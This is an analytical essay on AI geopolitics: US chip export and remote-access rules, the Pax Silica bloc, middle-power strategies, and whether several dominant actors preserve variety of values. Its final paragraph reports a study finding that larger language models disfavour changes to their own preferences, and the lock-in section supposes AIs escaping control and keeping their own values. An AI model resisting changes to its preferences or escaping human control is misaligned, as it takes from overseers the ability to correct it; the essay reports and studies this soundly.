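China was reluctant to import Nvidia's H200 chips. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese companies had American licences but that deliveries were negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing also granted case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company was reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China.

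Sales then picked up briefly. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, puts sales at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 3 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume.

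A day earlier, the Commerce Department had released new limits on renting advanced chips. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries already needed licences to buy these chips, but a company that couldn't buy them in Malaysia could still rent them there. Beijing protested when Washington spelled out the licence requirement in June. In *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, however, Liu (2026) reports that lawyers considered the guidance mostly a clarification.

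The new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this applies even if the data centre takes on Chinese customers long after it bought the chips. Centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely smuggling routes. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers file reports.

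The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. In a year, these could complete a training run of about 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The threshold is low enough to stop a Chinese developer from renting a frontier training cluster in one place, but it applies only to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A hundred unconnected centres could each rent out 750 chips without a licence, which would be plenty for serving customers because that work doesn't need fast links between sites. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are also exempt. Someone would have to check that chips rented under this exemption were really being used for recommendations.

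| Measure | Buying chips | Renting computing power | Using models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Nearly free for the US and 18 partners, limited for most others, strict limits for China | Partners' data centres couldn't rent outsiders enough for frontier training | Licence for exporting the most advanced closed weights, no new limits on online use |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Case by case for users in China | Buyers had to screen remote users | Not covered |
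| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licences for five more countries, with an exemption for American companies | Licence for data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100s | Drops the 2025 control on weights |

### Pax Silica

The United States has also been building a bloc called Pax Silica to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed, then India. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*).

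Pax Silica now has 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and find it odd that Canada and Mexico aren't members. In November the United States, India and eight other members, together fewer than half of the group, signed a further declaration that made protecting AI supply chains a shared task. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

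Pax Silica is still a weak bloc. The Diffusion Rule had put Singapore, India, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates in the middle group. The November rule shows that membership doesn't protect a country from new licensing. Washington consults its partners about supply chains but decides alone who gets its chips. If membership guaranteed access, countries would have a stronger reason to keep chips away from China, but Washington would lose the freedom to punish a member that let chips through to China.

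### Who may use the strongest models

Private companies have mostly set the tiers of access to models. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, as part of a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

In later releases, access depended on the user's work. Claude Fable is available to the general public, with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Claude Mythos is the same underlying model, available to approved organisations in fields such as cybersecurity. This is less restrictive than withholding the model altogether, because a foreign company that can't get Mythos can still use most of the model's general abilities through Fable. Fable is less useful to a hospital that needs help defending its network but can't get approval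 for Mythos.

A company's tiers are also less predictable than a government's. Under the Diffusion Rule, the US government published a list of countries and explained how a buyer could qualify for more chips, whereas a developer can refuse an applicant without giving a reason, and the applicant has nowhere to appeal. But companies know their customers better than officials do and can change their decisions as soon as they learn something new.

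The US government's June order on foreign access to Fable and Mythos overrode Anthropic's own tiers, for allies as well as for China. Thirteen days later, Washington hosted its second Pax Silica summit and promoted a shared commitment on AI there (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). The EU signed the declaration at about the same time, so the order evidently didn't deter it. However, signing required little of the EU, and its members may still be looking for alternatives to American models.

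In February, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, had presented the group as a rejection of "weaponised dependency", the use of another country's reliance as a threat (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). He presumably meant China, but an ally that had just lost access to Fable could have applied the phrase to the United States.

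### What China offers

China's main offer to other countries is open-weight models, which neither Beijing nor the developer can take back. This makes the models attractive to governments that fear being cut off, but it also gives China little leverage from supplying them. Because China has little leverage and anyone can use the models, including people in California, the countries that adopt them do not yet form a full bloc.

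Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17 percent of open-model downloads over a year ending in 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a rough measure of adoption, because a downloaded copy may serve a million people or never run. A Meituan model was among the three most used on OpenRouter in June 2026, which is better evidence of actual use, though only among that marketplace's customers.

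Hardware is the weak part of China's offer. Huawei makes far less AI compute than Nvidia, and Chinese developers want most of what Huawei makes. China can build data centres, power plants and telephone networks abroad, but it can't yet fill many foreign data centres with its own chips. A country that chooses Chinese models will therefore often run them on American chips, so the Chinese and American technology stacks are much less separate than the word "bloc" suggests.

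China also wants a larger role in writing the rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to help developing countries get AI and to discuss how to govern it. Xi Jinping again called for closer coordination on AI, this time among Asia-Pacific economies, at a business meeting before the November summit in Shenzhen (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026). The proposal appeals to countries that Pax Silica leaves out. But China's 28 partnerships with other countries show more interest in Chinese help than willingness to follow Chinese rules.

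### Does denial slow a rival or make it self-reliant?

An American ban on AI chip sales to China can reduce China's chip supply at first and increase it later. Suppose China makes 1 unit of AI chips a year and could import 4 more. With free trade, its own output grows by 30 percent a year. If America refuses to sell, Chinese companies have to buy at home, and the extra money and customers raise that growth to 80 percent.

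| Year | Chips added with trade | Chips added without trade | Total with trade | Total without trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 29.0 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 18.9 | 36.8 | 41.3 |

In this example, denial leaves China with fewer chips for five years and more from the sixth year on, so whether denial is worthwhile depends on when the advantage matters most. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 will care about the first two years, when denial cuts China's total by more than 70 percent, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades will care more about China's self-sufficient industry in later years.

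The growth rates are invented, and 80 percent may be too generous. Money and customers don't help Huawei much if it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Refusing to sell finished chips creates demand for Chinese substitutes, whereas refusing to sell memory and chipmaking machines limits the supply of those substitutes. A government worried about Chinese self-reliance could sell the chips and withhold the machines, roughly as the United States did with the H200 in 2026.

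Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for the H200 sales and thought that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. In 2026, Beijing restricted H200 imports even after Washington allowed them, and by August, James writes, domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market. This counts against the argument that selling good American chips to Chinese companies would keep them from investing in replacements. China evidently wants its own chips whatever America sells. It may want them because of earlier American controls, in which case the harm Huang feared had already happened.

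The controls have probably done more to limit how much AI China can run than how good its best models are. Moonshot was short of chips in July, yet its best model was only about three months behind in December. It is hard to know how much of the shortage the controls caused, since American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway. Smuggling and foreign rentals have also weakened the controls. If the November rule closes the rental route, the next year will be a better test of the controls.

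### What dependence can buy

Supporters of tiers hope that countries will accept rules in exchange for access. Let B be the yearly value of American technology to a country, S the value of the best substitute, and k the cost of following American rules. The country accepts the rules if

B − k > S

If B is 100 and S is 80, Washington can impose rules that cost the country up to 20. Suppose the country sees a 10 percent chance that Washington will cut it off anyway, leaving it with nothing that year. The expected value of American technology then falls to 90, and the most that Washington's rules can cost the country falls from 20 to 10. An order like the one in June can therefore reduce Washington's leverage even if it lasts only a few weeks, because customers will remember it the next time they choose a supplier.

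A supplier country should have more leverage over buyers of chips than over users of models. Good open-weight models are nearly as useful as closed ones for most ordinary purposes, so a country won't accept demanding conditions to keep access to a closed model. Nvidia's chips have no comparable substitute, so the US could use the Diffusion Rule to require expensive security from buyers who wanted more of them. But most of the rule's conditions concerned theft and smuggling, and a data centre could have met every condition while running a model that helped with bioweapons. American officials might also be able to use other countries' dependence on chips to get them to follow AI safety rules, but they haven't done so.

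Washington can threaten countries as well as reward them. The November rule mentions import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. The London think tank Chatham House expects such pressure to drive countries away. It argues that governments increasingly see reliance on foreign AI as a vulnerability and will accept higher costs and less mature technology to reduce it. Military spending could help these governments' domestic developers grow, and a collapse in AI investment would favour cheap models that are merely good enough.

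This seems right about ordinary models but premature about frontier ones. A European government can replace an American chatbot in its tax office this year, but not the American chips in its data centres, and resentment won't change that quickly. Chatham House itself describes a multipolar AI industry as speculative.

### Separate stacks, shared failures and verification

If the whole world ran on the same chips and models, one hidden flaw could affect everyone. Suppose this shared technology stack had a 5 percent chance each year of a severe failure that cut off service for everyone. With two independent stacks, each with the same 5 percent risk, the chance of both failing in the same year would be only 0.25 percent, but the chance of at least one failing would rise to 9.75 percent.

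Separation therefore helps with failures that stay inside one stack, such as an outage that stops hospitals from using their AI. It makes things worse when a failure in any one stack would harm everyone, such as an AI escaping human control or helping someone start a pandemic. In practice, the stacks also aren't fully independent. A Chinese model distilled from an American one may inherit its weaknesses, and both may run on Nvidia's chips.

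Separate stacks would also make an agreement to limit training harder to verify, because inspectors would lose some of the sales records they need to account for chips. Licensed H200 sales are especially well documented, because the exporter has to record who bought each chip, where it went and who may use it remotely. Smuggled chips have no such records. Only China knows exactly how many chips Huawei makes, so Washington can count fewer of China's chips when Chinese companies replace H200s with domestic ones.

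The November rule should reveal more about data centres outside China, since operators now have to find out who their customers' parent companies are. But it also gives Chinese developers a reason to move their work home, where American officials can see much less of it. If the United States later wants a cap on training runs, it may have to ask for inspections inside Chinese factories to get information that sales records would once have provided.

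## Middle powers as balancers, swing states or a third pole

Many of the countries subject to American chip rules also supply what is needed to make or run the chips. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the chips, South Korea makes most of their memory, and the Gulf states have money and energy that American developers want. These middle powers could use these assets to tip the contest between the leading powers, bargain with them, or compete with them.

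A *balancer* joins the weaker side to stop the stronger one from dominating. Britain did this in Europe for centuries, changing allies as different powers threatened to control the continent. A *swing state* aligns with whichever side offers more, as Egypt did when it exchanged Soviet support for American support in the 1970s. A *third pole* builds its own frontier AI.

A balancer has to be big enough to change the outcome and willing to change sides when the balance shifts. A swing state needs two powers that seriously want its support, each believing it might choose the other. A third pole needs chips, researchers and years of funding, plus some way to stop the leaders from cutting it off before it finishes. A swing state that sides with whoever offers the most may speed up the dominance that a balancer would resist, because the stronger side can usually offer more.

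### Swing power

The *Banzhaf index* measures an actor's voting power by how often its votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose A has 45 votes, B has 40 and C has 15, and a coalition needs 51 to win.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Members it can't win without |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 85 | A and B |
| A and C | 60 | A and C |
| B and C | 55 | B and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | none |

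Each actor is decisive in two coalitions, so all three have equal power, although A has three times as many votes as C. If A reaches 52 votes, it wins alone and the other two have no power. A would need to grow by only about 16 percent while the others did not grow, so a swing state can lose all its influence quite suddenly.

AI rivalry only partly resembles a weighted vote, because no particular share of the world's chips wins the contest and a nuclear-armed country can refuse to accept defeat. If compute were votes, America would already have won with its large majority of the world's AI compute, and China would have no power.

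Contributions to AI also don't add up the way votes do. A leading AI chip currently needs American design, Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and, in most cases, Korean memory. If all four are essential, only a coalition of all four countries wins, and each country, large or small, has a quarter of the power. If the American company Micron could make enough memory to replace South Korea's, South Korea's share would fall to zero. The index also treats every coalition as equally likely, but the Netherlands is far more likely to side with Washington than with Beijing.

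### What middle powers could withhold

| Asset | What would happen without it | How the leaders could retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography | Existing chip factories would keep running, but expansion would slow over several years | Washington could block American parts for the machines |
| Taiwanese fabrication | The supply of new AI chips would almost stop within weeks | Washington could reduce military support |
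| Korean memory | Production of AI chips would fall sharply within months | Tariffs, weaker security ties and more orders for Micron |
| Gulf capital and energy | Developers would look for other investors and, more slowly, other sites | Washington could refuse licences for chips |
| European market | American companies would lose revenue, and Europeans would lose the best models | Tariffs, or less intelligence for Ukraine |
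| Indian market | Developers would lose many users but less revenue | Tariffs and limits on chips |

The most powerful threats are the hardest to use because the countries that could make them depend on the United States. Taiwan could do the most damage, but it relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter an invasion. South Korea relies on American troops. The Netherlands is safer, but ASML builds the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds that American export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. It advises middle powers not to use their supplies as leverage at all, because that would invite a confrontation they want to avoid.

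The Netherlands would threaten Washington more by selling ASML's most advanced machines to China than by refusing to sell them to America. China can't buy these machines now, and they would help it overcome its shortage of chips. But the Netherlands could carry out this threat only once, because it couldn't take the machines back, and it would be strengthening a country that most of its allies fear.

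China can retaliate too. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025, Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories, and European carmakers soon warned of shortages. The chips were cheap and simple, which shows that a country can have leverage by controlling the supply of products far from the technological frontier.

### Bargaining for access

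Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave the best-known argument for joint bargaining at Davos in January 2026. He said that middle powers that negotiate alone with a great power do so from weakness and compete to be the most accommodating (Carney, 2026, *Davos 2026*). He argued that they should act together "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He wanted different coalitions for different issues, including one of democracies, so that its members would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the great powers and the giant cloud companies).

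In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026) objects that private companies, not states, are writing the rules of AI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, proposes that countries deal with the companies directly through "compute-for-access". A country would help a developer build a large data centre quickly, perhaps a gigawatt within one to two years, and the developer would guarantee to release its models there at the same time as in the United States. The developer would then have its own reason to lobby Washington against restrictions on that country.

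Leicht prefers this to a deal with the US government, which can bring unrelated disputes into the talks. In December 2025, for example, Washington raised food safety standards in negotiations over a technology agreement with Britain. But developers can also back out, as OpenAI did with its part of the British plan.

Compute-for-access wouldn't have helped in June 2026. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it responded to the government's order on foreign access by withdrawing Fable from everyone. A promise of equal access would have been kept even though nobody had access. The plan also covers only models on general sale. For a restricted model like Mythos, Leicht expects countries to have to meet American security standards, including limits on their companies' ties to China.

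Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends a tougher approach. It assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, and argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China. It recommends that the allies help, but demand in return frontier AI good enough for their national security. If the United States refuses and China offers it, they should be willing to change sides. As a backup, they should bind the United States not to use its eventual dominance to crush them.

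This is a swing state's strategy, and its main weakness is that China is not a strong alternative to America. China already gives away its best open-weight models, has few chips to spare, and can't offer a European country the military protection that America does. The threat to side with China would become more credible if China kept its best models private and overtook America, but by then the middle powers might have less that China needed.

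Washington is also trying to make switching harder. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would bar governments from combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target is China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both initiatives. But the letter doesn't mention China, so Washington could apply the same wording to an independent project by its allies. It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter.

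### A pooled laboratory

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford proposal, argues that no mid-sized economy can on its own overcome the American and Chinese lead, and calls for a frontier AI partnership. The University of Oxford's account of the proposal says countries acting together could be a "strong third voice" if the United States and China entered a new cold war.

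*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay published just after the Fable shutdown, estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters and local industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including researchers hired from American companies | $65 billion |
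| Buying existing companies, such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Rented and requisitioned computing power for the first months | $25 billion |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Even this might not be enough. Three million Nvidia Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 7 million H100s, four times what OpenAI used in December 2025. If OpenAI's compute quadruples each year, as in Epoch AI's illustration, it will have that much around the end of 2026, while the joint project would need four years to install the same amount. Leicht partly allows for this, since the laboratory would have few customers and could use nearly all its chips for research.

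The laboratory would also need American chips and, at first, American coding agents, so Washington could stop it early. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would restrict the machines, materials and memory that Nvidia needs if America blocked the chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the laboratory. But Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join while their relations with Washington remain good. Without South Korea, the shield would lack most of the world's advanced memory. Losing that memory would hurt Nvidia faster than losing any other input except Taiwan's chips.

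Leicht sees little point in a cheaper laboratory that tries to stay a few months behind the leaders. If America withheld its best models, followers would have nothing to copy, and if it didn't, they could buy access. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, thinks Europe should keep competing. In *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he warns that Europe would otherwise be left with "leftovers".

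Leicht's choice between locked and open models leaves out temporary restrictions like the one in June. A model several months behind the frontier could keep a tax office or hospital running for a few weeks until access returned. This would make a brief cutoff much less damaging, though it wouldn't make Europe a pole. Leicht agrees that such models have some uses.

guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, thinks the middle powers should pool their leverage and bargain for access instead. The coalition might still fail because Washington could win over its members one by one, but the same is true of the laboratory, which would cost vastly more.

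The laboratory is somewhat more vulnerable to American pressure than the bargaining coalition, though. Suppose four countries each have an independent 60 percent chance of resisting that pressure. If the laboratory needs all four, it has only a 13 percent chance of surviving. If each country controls an input that America can't replace, the coalition needs only one of them to hold out, and there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will. In practice, the last country left would face all of America's pressure alone and would probably give in. Still, a supplier can keep some leverage after its partners leave, while a laboratory that loses half its funding may never finish its work.

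### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

Amadori and colleagues, in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, want middle powers to form a coalition to stop the race. They think most countries will otherwise have to make a "Vassal's Wager", allying with one superpower and hoping that it respects their sovereignty after it wins. Their proposal resembles balancing, except that the coalition would act against both superpowers instead of helping the weaker one.

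Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would together impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

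The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. The European Union and India would just meet both conditions by themselves. The threshold protects early members from having to confront a superpower almost alone. As the coalition grew, countries would lose more by staying outside, and if one superpower joined, the other would face isolation.

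A coalition of countries with 20 percent of the world economy can hurt the United States but cannot stop it. Europe would lose American cloud services and perhaps American protection, and Washington could offer exemptions to any country that left the coalition. Amadori and colleagues accept that even completely isolating a superpower may fail once it believes victory is near. That would leave only the self-defence clause, and it is hard to believe that Europe or India would attack an American or Chinese data centre.

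MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, factories and cloud access. Middle powers could plausibly control the factories. Most of the chips and cloud services are American, so the agreement would be much stronger if the United States joined. Middle powers might do more by making it easier for the two leaders to agree, for instance by promising not to build what the leaders agree to give up.

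### Resilience without a frontier model

Before the Fable shutdown, Leicht and Ball argued in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers could compete and even lead in using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Leicht still prefers a version of this in which allies specialise in things American AI will need, such as factories, robots and facilities for testing new medicines. A country with a useful speciality has some protection against neglect, though less if America learns to do the same work at home.

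Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", keeping enough independent capacity in important areas that no single supplier can dictate terms. It favours AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other essential systems, where buyers care about who controls the software as well as its price. Middle powers would have little hope of competing with China on price, because China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

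Governments could pay for much of this through purchases they already make. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. One percent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for Europe's planned AI "gigafactories" (very large data centres). Brookings compares Airbus, which had capital and firm orders from its first customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had committees and standards but no product.

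Some countries have already done well without a frontier model. Chatham House cites reports that Ukrainian drones and military AI routinely outperform Western systems, and says that the US military has sought help from Ukrainian experts. But Chatham House deliberately excludes artificial general intelligence from its forecast of a multipolar AI industry. Skill at using AI would protect a country much less if the AI leaders' unreleased models could design better weapons than anyone else.

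### Ambition and resources in 2026

On 2 December 2026, seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, which will combine public computing power with private investment in a new laboratory. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the founders. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 and will start with a little over €1 billion. That is about 0.25% of what Leicht estimates a serious attempt would cost.

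| Group | Compute | Models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to seven gigafactories, the first due around mid-2028 | Mistral's models, and the new joint laboratory from 2027 |
| Japan | 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips planned for the Noetra project | A general model for industry around 2028, one for robots around 2030 |
| South Korea | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips promised in October 2025 | Four on Epoch AI's list of notable models in the first half of 2026 |
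| Gulf states | A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2025 | Open models such as the Emirates' Falcon |
| India | About 38,000 chips in a government-backed pool by late 2025 | Models for Indian languages |

Europe has the most money of the middle powers but spends little of it on AI. Its AI gigafactories are supposed to attract €30 billion in public and private funds, about 5 percent of what five American companies may invest in 2026 alone. Canada is also outspent. Meta plans to spend C$13 billion on one data centre in Alberta, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, compared with the Canadian government's C$2 billion for computing power. In their October *Joint Statement* (2026), Canada and the European Union promised to work together on sovereign computing, data and models, which could reduce duplication but doesn't close the spending gap with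 American companies.

South Korea has the best record in AI models for its size. It produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, and it also makes the memory that everyone needs. But it has been promised less than a tenth as many AI chips as are in Leicht's plan, and they come from Nvidia.

The Gulf comes closest in electricity, since the Abu Dhabi campus, at full size, would have about as much power as Leicht's entire project. But the campus needs American export licences for its chips, and much of it is meant for American companies. Leicht says the Emirates had trouble persuading Washington to allow the chips at all, so they could demand little else in return.

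None of these groups is on course to become a third pole. Each depends on chips that the US government could refuse to license, and none has committed enough money to keep training frontier models for several years. A joint project by Europe, Japan and South Korea might have a chance of becoming a third pole, but no such project exists, and a successful one would create a three-way contest with the dangers described earlier.

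For now, most of these countries are swing states, but only one of the leading powers can make them a strong offer. They can slow the leaders or get better terms from them, but they probably can't decide which one wins. Their best opportunity is in the next few years, while the United States still needs foreign factories and memory chips to expand.

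## Whether a few dominant actors keep enough variety of values

If middle powers can't decide which country leads, their citizens may have to live with the leader's values for a very long time. Having two or more leaders could prevent any one set of values from becoming permanent, but only if the leaders really differ and stay open to change.

### What lock-in means

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say a feature of the world is locked in at some moment if people couldn't predict its long-run fate before then but are much less uncertain about it afterwards. *Global value lock-in* happens when powerful actors could have adopted many different values before that moment, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others.

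Under this definition, values can be locked in even if more than one set survives. Suppose twenty value systems could have prevailed, and two powers each make a different one permanent. The other eighteen are gone, so global values are locked in even though the world has two poles.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks this is the best definition available but prefers a different term, because "lock-in" suggests that nobody can escape. In some of the most worrying cases, the rulers could change course at any time but never want to. A locked-in world can also keep changing. If the United States or China came to dominate after superintelligence, its system of government might change a great deal, but which country dominated could still matter in the very distant future.

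### How AI could make institutions last

Regimes usually change because rulers die, successors disagree with them, soldiers refuse orders or foreigners invade. MacAskill describes how advanced AI could remove each of these causes.

A government could preserve a set of goals by training an AI to enforce a constitution and storing copies of that AI in several places. As the working copies learned and changed, officials could reload the original and ask it whether the working copies still followed the rules, much as if Americans could ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton how to interpret their constitution.

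An army and police force of AIs built to obey that constitution wouldn't mutiny, and they could stop anyone from building AIs with other loyalties. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. A regime that could design its future citizens might not need surveillance, because those citizens would sincerely support it.

A country that dominates the world has no rival that could overthrow it. Weaker states could also be safe under *defence dominance*, when holding territory is much easier than taking it. Castles once gave defenders this advantage, until attackers learned how to defeat them. The advantage could become permanent if defenders still had it when nothing important was left to invent.

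To preserve its values with AI, a regime needs AI whose goals people can reliably set and check, which nobody can yet build. An AI the regime can't control might preserve its own values instead.

A regime that was secure for only 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, so it wouldn't need permanent control at the start. MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the regime has a 10 percent chance of losing power in each stage. It has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years. If the risk instead halves after each stage, it has an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

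### Three imaginary worlds

The argument that having several powerful actors prevents lock-in assumes that they hold different values, that each can resist the others, and that none permanently fixes the values within its own sphere. Each of these configurations gives reason to doubt a different assumption.

| Imaginary world | Do the actors differ? | Can each resist the others? | Can values still change inside each? |
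|---|---|---|---|
| Two stable dictatorships | Yes | Yes | No |
| Five firms with nearly identical models | No | Yes, in the market | Yes, but probably in the same direction |
| Two rivals with a permanent treaty | Yes | Not if one wants to leave the treaty | Depends on the terms |

Suppose two dictatorships with opposed ideologies divide the world, and each uses AI to enforce its own. If neither can conquer the other, both could last indefinitely. People could still see another way of life and perhaps escape to it, which they couldn't do under a single world dictatorship. About three million East Germans left for the West before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. But a dictatorship can block escape, as East Germany did with the wall, and AI guards would be harder to get past than human ones.

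The five firms compete hard and none can shut out the others, but they train on much the same text, use similar methods and copy each other's successes. Customers therefore get low prices but very little choice of values. A flaw in one model is probably in all five, and adding a sixth firm that worked the same way wouldn't fix either problem.

In the treaty case, two countries agree that all their military and police AIs will uphold the treaty, and each country checks the other's AIs. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if people learned to read an AI's goals from its weights, and that both sides might want such a treaty to avoid the damage of war. Once neither country could leave, the two would form a singleton in Bostrom's sense on everything the treaty covered. A treaty that banned only attacks would leave both societies free to change their minds about everything else.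 One that also banned new AI developers or fixed each side's share of the world's resources would leave them much less free. The same is true of joint rule by the United States and China.

### Why number is not variety

Suppose each of four actors has a 50 percent chance of closing off future change. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one actor stays open to change is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. If all four outcomes depend on the same cause, such as a flaw in an AI that they all use, the chance is only 50 percent, because either all four stay open or none does.

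Real actors would be somewhere in between. If a shared cause decides the outcome half the time and the four actors are independent otherwise, the chance is 72 percent. Doubling the number of actors to eight raises it only to 75 percent, while halving how often the shared cause decides the outcome raises it to 83 percent. In this example, making the actors more independent helps much more than adding new ones.

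On average, though, two of the four actors stay open whether or not they are independent. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises a related objection. It accepts that events this century could have extremely lasting effects but finds no evidence in MacAskill's essay that they would predictably make the future better or worse. Narrowing the range of possible futures might hardly affect how good the future is on average.

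Variety of values is better treated as insurance than as valuable in itself. If one society stays open and discovers that the others have made a terrible mistake, it may be able to persuade them, take in refugees or at least do better itself. Variety gives little protection if the other societies can't be persuaded and their people can't leave.

Having more actors also raises the chance that at least one has terrible values. If each of four actors has an independent 10 percent chance of having them, the chance that at least one does is 34 percent. With a single ruler the chance is 10 percent, but everyone would suffer the consequences. So, as with separate technology stacks, having several actors is safer only if each one's failures stay within its own borders.

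### How alike are the leading models?

If the dominant actors use similar AI models, they could fail for the same reason, especially if governments rely on the models for advice. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The researchers represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 for a perfect match. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The researchers warn that combining several models may therefore not produce real diversity.

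Much of that similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers that expressed clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold the original study used for convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so a smaller convergence effect remains.

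It is unclear how varied people's answers would be, since comparing time to a river is one of the oldest human metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models wrote most of them. They found that rewording the request cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 to about 35 percent but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

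In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. More capable models had more similar preferences. The researchers suspect this is because the models' training text overlaps.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were less favourable to future changes in their own preferences. This tendency would matter a great deal if such models ran a government, though the finding doesn't show that today's models would resist retraining. But the researchers also moved a model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, so developers could make their models differ if they wanted to.

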